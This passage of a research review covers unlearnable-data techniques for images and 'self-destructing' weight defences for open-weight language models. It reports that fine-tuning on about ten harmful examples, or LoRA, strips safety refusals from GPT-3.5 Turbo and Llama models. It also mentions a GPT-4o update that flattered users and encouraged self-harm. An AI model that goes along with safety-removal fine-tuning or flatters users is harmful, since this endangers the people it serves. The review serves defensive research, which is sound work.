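# Making models resist training on hazardous tasks: lessons from unlearnable data

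## What does it mean for data or a model to resist later training?

Machine learning models acquire their abilities by training on data. Anyone with suitable data can train a model for their own purposes, and anyone with a copy of a finished model can train it further. Researchers who study resistance to training look for ways to alter the data or the model beforehand so that this later training achieves little or requires a great deal of resources.

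Someone may want to post photographs of themselves online without helping anyone build a face recognition system. Before posting, they can add to each photograph a pattern too faint for people to notice, computed so that a network trained on the photographs learns the pattern instead of the face. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) simulated this in *Unlearnable Examples* by altering the training photographs of 50 people in a collection that covered 10,575, then training a recognition network on the whole collection. The network correctly identified unaltered photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But the protection was far from complete. The system still did well on the 50 when the task was to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, because it had learned from photographs of the other 10,525 people what distinguishes one face from another.

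If a developer publishes a language model for anyone to download, an oppressive government could train it further to pick out dissidents. Before publishing, the developer can try to change the model's internal numbers so that this further training goes badly but the model stays good at its intended work. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on a very small language model, using professional biographies. The goal was to keep the model from being trained to guess the subject's gender while preserving its usefulness for identifying the subject's profession. Training the altered model on the gender task worked only about as well as training a network with no prior training, and the altered model could still identify professions.

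### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets them. It needs a loss, which is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight at once, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step that way:

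θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t), D)

Here θ stands for all the weights, D for the training data, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. Training repeats this step many times, following the slope without checking whether the network is learning what its owner wants. Both kinds of protection exploit this. Altered photographs let the loss fall without the network learning anything useful. An altered model starts from weights where, as Henderson and colleagues picture it, training on the harmful task gets stuck in a poor local optimum.

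Developers train large models in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a huge, general dataset, which for language models contains trillions of words and word fragments. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests later, by fine-tuning it.

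Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which needs less memory because it freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. Where the model holds a table of weights W₀, LoRA uses W₀ + BA, in which B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one, and it trains only B and A. Suppose W₀ has 12,288 rows and as many columns, or about 151 million numbers. If B has two columns and A has two rows, the correction takes about 49,000 numbers. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and could shrink the file of changes to 35 megabytes. The result performed about as well as full fine-tuning. LoRA is awkward for a developer who wants to prevent fine-tuning, because it makes fine-tuning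 possible on cheaper hardware and because it leaves the developer's carefully altered weights unchanged and adds a correction to them.

### Training as a map

It helps to have one notation for both cases. Write θ0 for the weights at which a training run starts and D for the data it uses. Write A for the whole procedure: the number of steps, their size, the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA, any cleaning of the data beforehand. The weights at the end are then A(θ0, D). (This A is a procedure and has nothing to do with the small table in LoRA.)

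Data protection changes D by replacing each input x with x + δ, where no part of δ may exceed a perturbation budget ε. Huang and colleagues let each pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. The aim is for A(θ0, D′), where D′ is the altered data, to perform poorly on unaltered inputs.

A weight-level defence replaces θ0 with modified weights θ0′ before release. The developer wants A(θ0′, D) to perform poorly at the harmful task whenever D is harmful. The modified weights θ0′ must still be useful, and ideally A(θ0′, D) should be too when D is harmless. This last requirement has no counterpart for the photographs, which only need to look right to people.

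The *protector* is the party that tries to prevent learning, whether it owns data or develops models. The *trainer* is the party that trains on the protected data, or fine-tunes the protected model, against the protector's wishes. In both settings, the protector acts first and cannot undo its action.

Huang and colleagues assume a protector who can alter their own photographs once, before posting them, but cannot see the rest of the dataset or influence the training. The trainer picks A and also θ0, which may be random or come from a model someone else pretrained. A protector who cannot see these choices designs the alteration on a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the trainer's. In the face experiment, the researchers computed the patterns on one type of network, using photographs of 100 other people to help, and then trained another type of network on the resulting data.

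The developer of a released model has more control in one respect, since it sets every number in θ0′. But after release, the trainer has a complete copy of the model, chooses both D and A, and can privately try many combinations and keep the best.

Much of the literature uses other names for these parties. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of data poisoning, calls whoever manipulates training data the "attacker". It classes manipulation that raises a model's errors across the board as a violation of availability, because legitimate users lose a working system, hence the term "availability poisoning". In that vocabulary, the person with the photographs is the attacker and the company that scrapes them is the victim. Huang and colleagues call the same person the defender. In papers on fine-tuning, the attacker is usually the trainer. *A Survey on Unlearnable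 Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds little difference between unlearnable data and availability poisoning except the intent, so a remedy for sabotage can also help a trainer learn from protected photographs.

"Unlearnable" is also easy to confuse with "unlearning". Unlearnable data resists being learned, whereas machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of data a model has already trained on, for instance because a person has asked for their data to be deleted. Li and colleagues describe the first as preventive and the second as corrective. Both matter for released models, because a developer may use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge before release and then has to ask whether fine-tuning will bring it back.

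Both lines of work are fairly recent. The work on data goes back to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), which studied a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. Biggio and colleagues calculated how moving one added training point would shift the trained boundary, then moved it in the direction that harmed the classifier most. When the classifier was trained on 100 examples to tell two handwritten digits apart, a single point raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Early attempts to do the same to deep networks had only slight effects. In 2021 Huang and colleagues applied the idea to privacy, altering whole training sets with what they called error-minimising noise. The work on model weights began with the "task blocking" proposal that Henderson and colleagues developed in 2022–23. They borrowed methods from meta-learning,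 which prepare a model to learn new tasks quickly, and reversed the goal.

### Why fine-tuning worries developers

Users reach a closed model only through its developer's interface, and the developer can restrict or withdraw access, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, change and pass on. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025 and then returned to the old version after finding that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. They add that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs do not help much either, because a user who runs the model can switch them off, leaving only the protections the developer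 has built into the weights.

How much resistance to later training matters depends on what the models can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that leading open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, and names resistance to harmful fine-tuning as a key goal for the open-weight ecosystem.

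In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that normally refused harmful requests. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and the other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through a paid service. They varied the number and kind of training examples. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 grade every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and calculated the share of answers that scored 5.

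| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals and cost less than $0.20. For Llama, training on the same ten examples took five steps of gradient descent. The last two rows are in some ways more troubling, since Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets that people use with no bad intent. Other groups found much the same at the time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Lermen and colleagues, who used LoRA to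 reverse the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200.

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can limit the damage by adding safe examples to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model cannot require users to add safe examples. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) places a closed model with a fine-tuning service closer in risk to an open model than to an ordinary closed one. Peter Henderson, who wrote the article, also worked on both the Qi study and the task-blocking study.

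These results show only that fine-tuning can remove refusals. The fine-tuned models answered from what they already knew, and ten examples could hardly have taught them virology. Qi and colleagues take the easy reversal as a sign that safety training had made only fairly shallow changes. Harmful fine-tuning can also aim to teach a model new skills or knowledge, which presumably takes more data and computing. In August 2025, OpenAI studied that threat by fine-tuning its own gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*). The resulting model was less capable than o3, a closed model the company already offered. That is some reassurance about one release, but it comes from the model's limited capability, not from any resistance to training in its weights, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each stronger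 model.

### Task blocking

Henderson and colleagues define task blocking as training a model so that it is hard to adapt to a harmful task but stays useful for desired ones. They call the result a "self-destructing model." Whoever trains the model has to know the harmful task in advance and have data that represent it.

The definition of cost is precise. Let M measure performance at the harmful task, let Dₙ be n examples of that task, and let θʳ be random weights. The trainer may try any procedure A within some budget and keep the best one. The benefit of starting from the released model is then

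max M(A(θ0′, Dₙ)) − max M(A(θʳ, Dₙ)),

where each maximum runs over the procedures the trainer can afford. Blocking succeeds when the difference is zero or less, so that the released weights give the trainer no head start. Where examples are plentiful, a random network may learn the task anyway, and the sensible measure is computing: how much of it the trainer saves, on the way to a given level of performance, by starting from θ0′. The experiment with the biographies measured only the benefit from limited data.

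This definition does not require the harmful task to be impossible to learn. At most, protection can make the task as hard to learn as it would be from random weights, and a trainer who can download a comparable unprotected model can start from that instead. In the view of Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and a practical defence can only make the work onerous. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning therefore means little without the training budget used in the tests, including the number of steps, the number of examples and the amount of computing.

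## How can small changes to data stop a network from learning?

The data owner chooses only δ, the change to each input, and would like the finished model to do as badly as possible on ordinary images. For training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the problem is to

maximise E[L(f(x; θ(δ)), y)] over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where θ(δ) minimises Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

Here f(x; θ) is the network's output for input x, and E is an average over unaltered test images. The lower line describes the trainer, who will fit the altered images as closely as possible whatever the protector does. This is called a bilevel problem because its objective depends on the solution of another optimisation problem. To solve it directly, the protector needs an inner loop that simulates training and an outer loop that adjusts δ based on the result.

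The outer loop is where the trouble starts. To improve δ by gradient descent, the protector has to know how a small change in one pixel would alter the final weights. The pixel matters at each training step in two ways: its image enters that step's slope, and earlier steps have already shifted the weights because of it. Differentiating the update rule θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L gives

dθ(t+1)/dδ = (I − ηH(t)) · dθ(t)/dδ − η · ∂(∇L)/∂δ,

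where I is the identity matrix and H(t) holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The effect on the final weights comes from applying this rule through the whole run. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so δ contains about 154 million numbers. Sixty passes through the images, in batches of 128, take about 23,000 steps. The protector must store or recompute the weights at every one of them, and all this work pays for a single outer step. After it the simulated training starts again.

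The inner problem has an exact solution for simple classifiers like the one Biggio and colleagues poisoned in 2012, but finding one for deep networks is infeasible, as Fowl, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). Simulating only a few training steps takes less computation, but a 2017 attempt along those lines had little effect on deep networks. DeepConfuse, a 2019 method that trains a second network to produce the noise, took five to seven days of processor time even on simple datasets. In 2021 two groups had more success by solving a different, easier problem.

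### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues dropped the test loss altogether. They looked for noise and weights that both make the training loss small:

minimise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over both θ and δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The noise that solves this "min-min" problem is meant to protect the data by making it easier to fit. Gradient descent changes the weights in response to error, so if the noise already makes an image easy to classify, the image produces almost no gradient and the network learns almost nothing from it. The protector has to find out by experiment whether the test loss then rises.

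On CIFAR-10 the procedure ran as follows, with an untrained ResNet-18 (a standard image network with 18 layers) as the surrogate model:

1. Train the surrogate for 10 steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate's weights still. For each image, take 20 steps of x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(∇ₓL)), with α = ε/10.
3. Measure the surrogate's error on the altered training images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise go back to training the surrogate.

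Projected gradient descent updates the images. It moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, then clips the result to within ε of the original value. Huang and colleagues stress that the surrogate must be trained for only a few steps. Presumably a well-trained surrogate would already recognise the content without the noise, so adding noise could barely lower the loss. The whole process took about 60% as much computation as an ordinary training run.

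This version, called sample-wise noise, gives each image its own noise. The alternative, class-wise noise, adds the same pattern to every image in a class, such as all the cats. Huang and colleagues made class-wise noise from a fifth of the training images, using each image in turn to adjust its class's pattern by one step. This took about 10% of the computation of a training run. They then trained four kinds of network on the altered data, with ε = 8/255, and tested them on unaltered images. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

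| Network | Unaltered training data | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 91.27% | 29.00% | 16.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.77% | 19.93% | 16.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.42% | 18.89% | 13.45% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.04% | 20.25% | 14.71% |

The noise always came from a ResNet-18, but it also worked well against networks the protector had not simulated. Class-wise noise, which all images of a class share, was stronger, and even random noise damaged learning when applied this way. However, a trainer could easily get around random class-wise noise by stopping early, because the network learned useful features for about fifteen passes through the data before it deteriorated. Error-minimising noise kept accuracy low throughout training.

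Using the same pattern for every image in a class is less secure, because anyone who obtains one original image can subtract it from the altered version to recover the pattern, then remove that pattern from the other images. Sample-wise noise, which gives each image its own pattern, avoids this weakness and suits people who each protect their own photographs.

### Adversarial poisons

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a finished network misclassify it. As Li and colleagues point out, such attacks ordinarily happen at test time and leave training alone. Fowl and colleagues used adversarial examples as training data, with their correct labels still attached. They trained one network on clean images, froze its weights θ*, and solved

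maximise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ) over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

This problem doesn't depend on a training run, so solving it needs no inner loop. Each image takes 250 steps of projected gradient descent, now used to increase the loss, and the protector can process images one at a time as they arrive. However, the protector needs a network trained on clean data, which a social media company could easily have but a private person might not.

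A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 6.25% on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test set. Five architectures scored between 6% and 11%. When the perturbation budget was halved to ε = 4/255, the ResNet-18 scored 40%.

A score below chance means that the network learned something incorrect. Fowl and colleagues propose that the noise contains real features of another class. To make the frozen network mistake a dog for a cat, the attack adds faint cat features to the dog picture. Because that picture is labelled "dog", the trainer's network learns to use the cat features as evidence for dogs, and it then labels an unaltered cat "dog". To check this, the researchers pushed every image of a class towards the same wrong class, and the newly trained network confused exactly the pairs of classes they had chosen. They also trained a network on the altered images with the frozen network's wrong labels in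 place of the true ones. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the added features were informative but had been paired with the wrong labels.

The choice of wrong class matters more when a dataset has many classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, noise that only raised the loss cut accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while noise aimed at an assigned wrong class cut it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that unaimed attacks push images into a few classes, so the added features are little help in sorting images into 1,000 classes.

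Huang and colleagues had also tried adversarial noise on training images, computed in 20 steps, but when each image had its own noise the network learned almost as usual. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the difference between this result and Fowl and colleagues' to the number of steps. This fits the wrong-class account, because more steps under the same ε can add stronger features of the other class, until a new network can predict the label better from them than from the animal itself. But the step count is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fowl and colleagues also included random image transformations when computing the noise, which may have helped it stay effective after the trainer's cropping and flipping. And they made effective, though weaker, poisons with the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step.

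Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, sort the many later variants into four families: those that optimise a classification error, use more of the training process as a guide, build a learnable pattern directly, or target image generators. Only three of the 48 entries in their table of methods have evidence from systems or people outside the researchers' control, so nearly everything known about the mechanism comes from laboratory benchmarks.

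### Noise as a shortcut

Error-minimising noise lowers the surrogate's loss and adversarial noise raises a frozen network's loss, but both ruin the data for training. The most common explanation is that both create a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is absent or useless at test time. Shortcuts also occur in unmodified data. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass behind them and fail when a cow stands on a beach.

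A classifier with two inputs can show the effect. The content input is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The background input is +0.5 or −0.5, regardless of the animal. Four training examples cover all the combinations. The score is w₁ × content + w₂ × background, and a positive score means "cat". The loss for each example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score if the animal is a cat and the negative of the score if it is a dog. Both weights start at zero, where the loss is 0.693, and the step size η is 1.

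The protector now adds 3 to the background of each cat and subtracts 3 from the background of each dog.

| Training run | w₁ (content) | w₂ | Training loss | Correct on unaltered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data, 1 step | 0.50 | 0 | 0.474 | 4 of 4 |
| Unaltered data, 10 steps | 2.26 | 0 | 0.099 | 4 of 4 |
| Altered data, 1 step | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.009 | 2 of 4 |
| Altered data, 10 steps | 0.56 | 1.66 | 0.005 | 2 of 4 |

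The first step changes the content weight by the same amount in both runs. Each later update is proportional to the remaining error, which is close to zero on the altered data. In step two, the content weight increases by 0.38 on unaltered data but only 0.009 on altered data. After ten steps on the altered data, the classifier gives an unaltered cat with background −0.5 a score of 0.56 − 0.83 = −0.27 and calls it a dog. Longer training does not fix this, because the ratio of w₂ to w₁ approaches 2.5 and any ratio above 2 produces the same mistake.

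A shift of 3 is plausible even when no pixel can move by more than 8/255 of its range, because the pattern covers the whole picture. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, and a classifier adds them up with weights of +1 or −1 that match the direction of each change, the total moves by about 96 times the full range of one pixel.

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for a coordinate like this in real noise. They labelled each image's noise with that image's label, then fitted a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted pixel values, to the noise alone. It reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimising noise, DeepConfuse noise and adversarial noise aimed at a chosen class, and 91.5% on adversarial noise not aimed at a chosen class. A linear classifier trained on the actual images reached 49.9%. The noise is therefore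 described as linearly separable. This held even for noise computed separately for each image, which Huang and colleagues had believed to have no explicit correlation with the label.

The separability could have been a side effect, so Yu and colleagues also made separable noise without looking at any image. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around that corner, stretched each coordinate of a point into a square patch of pixels, and scaled the result down until it was faint. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise scored 13.54%. Making the noise took under three seconds, compared with roughly an hour for error-minimising noise. The patches were necessary because noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel lost its effect under the random crops and flips of ordinary training.

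The noise also works selectively. When Yu and colleagues added it to a single class, the network correctly classified 2.7% of that class's images and 94.7% of the others. It used the noise as a shortcut for that class and learned the content of the remaining classes, much as in Huang and colleagues' face experiment.

### How simple does the shortcut have to be?

These experiments show that linearly separable noise is enough to stop a network from learning. Yu and colleagues also suggested that the noise must be linearly separable, but Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues found a counterexample in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023). Autoregressive noise uses a different rule for each class to compute each pixel's noise from that of its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted this noise with only 39.58% accuracy, below the 53.88% it got on the images themselves, yet the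 noise protects CIFAR-10 about as well as error-minimising noise does.

This is likely because how simple a pattern is depends on the network. Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image, so they can easily learn a rule that links neighbouring pixels, whereas a linear classifier can't represent it well. The shortcut explanation is consistent with this if a shortcut is anything the trainer's network learns more easily than the content. But this definition makes the explanation harder to test, because nobody can tell in advance what a given network will learn easily.

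Liu and colleagues nevertheless returned to linear classifiers, using one as their only surrogate. They trained it on the clean images and froze it. Then they adjusted the noise δ for each image x so that the classifier predicted the correct label from δ alone. They also optimised δ, with less weight, so that the classifier assigned similar probabilities to all classes when given x − δ. The protector releases x − δ, and a network trained on it learns the noise pattern with its sign reversed. The method took 41 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for adversarial poisons. A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 12.77% accuracy, and four other architectures reached between 14% and 20%. So the protector does not need a deep network, at least against ordinary training.

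They also tested whether networks can predict a class from the noise alone. They added the noise from a randomly chosen training image to an unaltered test image, then checked whether the trained network predicted the class that the noise came from. It did so 96% of the time for the linear method's noise and more than 99% of the time for autoregressive noise, but only 18% of the time for robust error-minimising noise, a variant designed with adversarial training in mind. Some protections, then, do not work by letting the network infer a label directly from the noise.

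Liu and colleagues propose a common mechanism: protected data make deep networks behave more like linear classifiers. Their evidence is indirect. They moved test images one small step in the direction that increases the loss and measured how much accuracy fell, reasoning that a single straight step does the most damage when a network is nearly linear. For all eight protections they tried, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 percentage points more when half of the training images carried noise than when none did. This result fits their hypothesis but does little to distinguish it from other explanations, because a network trained to respond to faint patterns should be sensitive to faint changes whether or not it is linear.

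### Mutual information

Linear separability also leaves a puzzle about depth. According to Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, linear classifiers trained on protected CIFAR-10 images still score over 30% on the unaltered test set, while deep networks can drop to 10%. If the noise were only a linear shortcut, one would expect the linear classifier to suffer at least as much. (The two-input example above fails completely, so it overstates the harm to a linear model.)

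Their alternative starts from a network's features, the numbers its earlier layers pass to the final classifying layer. Write Z for the features of an original image and Z′ for those of its altered version. The mutual information between them is

I(Z, Z′) = E[ log( p(z, z′) / (p(z) p(z′)) ) ],

which is zero when one set of features carries no information about the other and grows as they become more closely related. On this account, a protection works to the extent that it lowers I(Z, Z′). What the network learns about altered images then has little bearing on unaltered ones.

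A linear classifier's features are the pixels themselves, so noise within ε can barely change how the original and altered data relate. In a deep network, successive layers can amplify a small difference. Zhu and colleagues compared six models, from a linear classifier to ResNet-18, and found that the losses of mutual information and accuracy both tended to grow with depth.

The evidence across protections is more mixed. Mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto one dimension and checked that several estimators showed the same trend. On CIFAR-10 the estimate was 0.71 for clean data, 0.67 for random noise, 0.64 for error-minimising noise and 0.59 for adversarial poisons. They report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the drop in mutual information and the drop in accuracy. But this correlation covers only ten kinds of noise,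 and two of them, harmless random noise and their own new method, are at the extremes. For the eight earlier protections alone, the correlation calculated from the same figures is 0.57. Autoregressive noise has the lowest mutual information of those eight but only the fifth-largest drop in accuracy.

The new method is better evidence for the theory, because Zhu and colleagues designed it to reduce mutual information. Mutual information is too hard to minimise directly, so they prove an upper bound on it, assuming that the altered features of each class roughly follow a normal distribution. The bound contains the term ½ E[log det Σ_Y], where Σ_Y is the covariance of the features within class Y, so the bound falls as the features of a class bunch together. They therefore chose noise that makes the features of a class point in the same direction and keeps the classes apart. A ResNet-18 trained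 on the altered data scored 9.95%, which is chance level. This shows that the theory is useful for designing noise, but it does not rule out the shortcut account, since a strong shortcut would also bunch each class's features together.

### What networks learn from protected data anyway

These explanations all try to account for low test accuracy, but a network can have low test accuracy and still have learned something useful. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on protected CIFAR-10 data, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned only the noise, accuracy should have been no higher than the 36% reached by starting with an untrained network.

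| Protection on the original training data | Best accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79% |
| Adversarial poisons | 69.99% |

Error-minimising noise does well on this test, and the other kinds do much less well. With adversarial poisons, the useful features kept improving during training while test accuracy stayed near or below chance, as one would expect if the noise consists of real features with the wrong labels. With autoregressive and random noise, the useful features appeared in the early passes and then decayed. These results are best cases for the trainer, since they use the best moment in each training run and require some clean labelled images. Still, low accuracy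 is not proof of protection if the protector cares about what a company's model contains as well as its score.

Another way to separate the two kinds of noise comes from Ye, Su and Qian (2025). In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* they measured how much the training loss can change when one layer's weights θₗ move within a small radius r:

max |L(θₗ + v) − L(θₗ)| over ‖v‖ ≤ r.

A small value means that the loss is flat around the current weights, so training steps achieve little. A parameter counts as learnable if its value exceeds a threshold taken from clean training. On CIFAR-10, error-minimising noise left 19% as many learnable parameters as clean data did, while adversarial poisons left 164% as many. This fits the view that a network stops learning under error-minimising noise but keeps learning the wrong things from adversarial poisons. However, flatness is a poor general explanation.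 On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, five of the six protections tested left more learnable parameters than clean data did, and accuracy was still 5% or less.

Later tests show how much the original results depend on the training set-up. Error-minimising noise left ResNet-18 at 20% accuracy in 2021, but at 24% in tests by Zhu and colleagues, 25% in those by Liu and colleagues and 27% in those by Ye and colleagues. With adversarial poisons, accuracy was 6–7% in the original paper and 11%, 19% and 30% in the same three sets of tests. Ordinary training choices can account for differences of this size. Liu and colleagues got 19% for adversarial poisons when they trained with random crops and flips, and 36% without them.

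A trainer may also want something other than a classifier. Ye and colleagues trained one network to classify scenes, find key points, estimate depth and divide images into regions, using Taskonomy, a dataset labelled for many visual tasks. Four established protections did not significantly change the network's performance and had about as much effect as random noise. In the 2021 face experiment, the protected people had remained easy to match across photographs, which was an early sign of this problem.

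The change of task may not be the cause. The noise failed on Taskonomy even for scene classification, the kind of task it is meant for, so training on several tasks at once may weaken it, or this dataset may be harder to protect. Ye and colleagues also computed error-minimising noise specifically for other tasks, using the loss of one task or the summed loss of several, and that noise had little effect.

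## Which training methods learned from protected data anyway?

The protections described so far work against ordinary training. A trainer who gets poor results, or merely suspects that the images carry noise, can train differently or clean the images first. Any training method or preprocessing step that lets a model learn despite the protection is a countermeasure. Trainers can exploit two requirements of the protection: the noise has to be faint, and the label has to be easier to predict from the noise than from the picture.

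### Adversarial training

Researchers developed adversarial training to make networks resist adversarial examples. Before each update, the trainer shifts every image in whichever direction raises the loss most, by at most a radius ρ per pixel value, and then trains on the shifted images:

minimise Σᵢ max L(f(x′ᵢ + aᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over θ, where each maximum runs over |aᵢ| ≤ ρ.

Here x′ᵢ is a protected image. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that training this way limits the loss on the original data. The core of the argument is short. The original image x differs from x′ by at most ε. If ρ is at least ε, one of the permitted shifts leads straight back to x, so

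L(f(x; θ), y) ≤ max L(f(x′ + a; θ), y).

A network that handles the worst shift therefore also handles the original image, which was not in its training data. Tao and colleagues add that adversarial training makes a network rely less on features that a tiny change can erase or reverse. Protective noise must consist of such features because it is itself a tiny change.

Adversarial training can overcome protective noise even when its radius is smaller than the noise's. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise at ε = 8/255. Ordinary training reached 13.20% accuracy on unaltered test images. Adversarial training with ρ = 4/255 reached 88.62%, within a point of what the same method achieved on unaltered training data. This is still below the 94.66% that ordinary training reaches on unaltered data, and every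 update needs several extra gradient calculations to find the shifts.

The radius also has to suit the noise. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) repeated the test without random crops and flips. Accuracy rose from 10.09% at a radius of ρ = 0 to 76.53% at 6/255, then fell to 61.70% at 16/255, presumably because large shifts also hide the content.

### Robust error-minimising noise

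Fu and colleagues traced the failure of error-minimising noise to the training loss. The noise makes the loss small at x + δ, but nearby images can still have a large loss. Adversarial training looks for those nearby images, so it still gets a gradient and the network still learns. Fu and colleagues therefore looked for noise that keeps the loss small even after the worst shift:

minimise Σᵢ min max L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ + aᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over θ,

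where the inner minimum runs over |δᵢ| ≤ ε and the maximum over |aᵢ| ≤ ρ′. The protector chooses ρ′ as a guess at the trainer's radius. This "min-min-max" problem puts a simulated adversarial trainer inside the earlier min-min problem. To update an image's noise, the protector finds the worst shift by projected gradient descent, treats that shift as fixed, and moves δ to lower the loss there. The surrogate model then trains on the altered and shifted images.

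The guess ρ′ must be smaller than ε. Otherwise the shift a can equal −δ and cancel the noise, so the worst-case loss cannot drop below the loss on the original image. The protector must also simulate the trainer's random crops and flips and average the loss over them. When Fu and colleagues left out this step, adversarial training at 2/255 recovered 91.69% accuracy, versus 25.41% with it.

The robust noise in this table assumes ρ′ = 4/255. All figures are accuracy on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test set.

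| Trainer's radius ρ | Unaltered data | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisons | Robust error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 48.16% |

Adversarial poisons fail at the smallest radius. The robust noise still lowers accuracy by 41 points at 4/255, but noise made to resist a strong trainer is less effective against an ordinary one. When the noise was made with ρ′ = 1/255, ordinary training reached only 13.05% accuracy.

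The protection also depends heavily on the trainer's network. Fu and colleagues computed the noise using a ResNet-18. At ρ = 4/255, a ResNet-50 scored 40.65%, a VGG-16 scored 65.23%, and a DenseNet-121 scored 81.48%, close to the 83.27% it reached on unaltered data. A trainer could have defeated the robust noise by trying a few architectures.

### Compression, augmentation and purification

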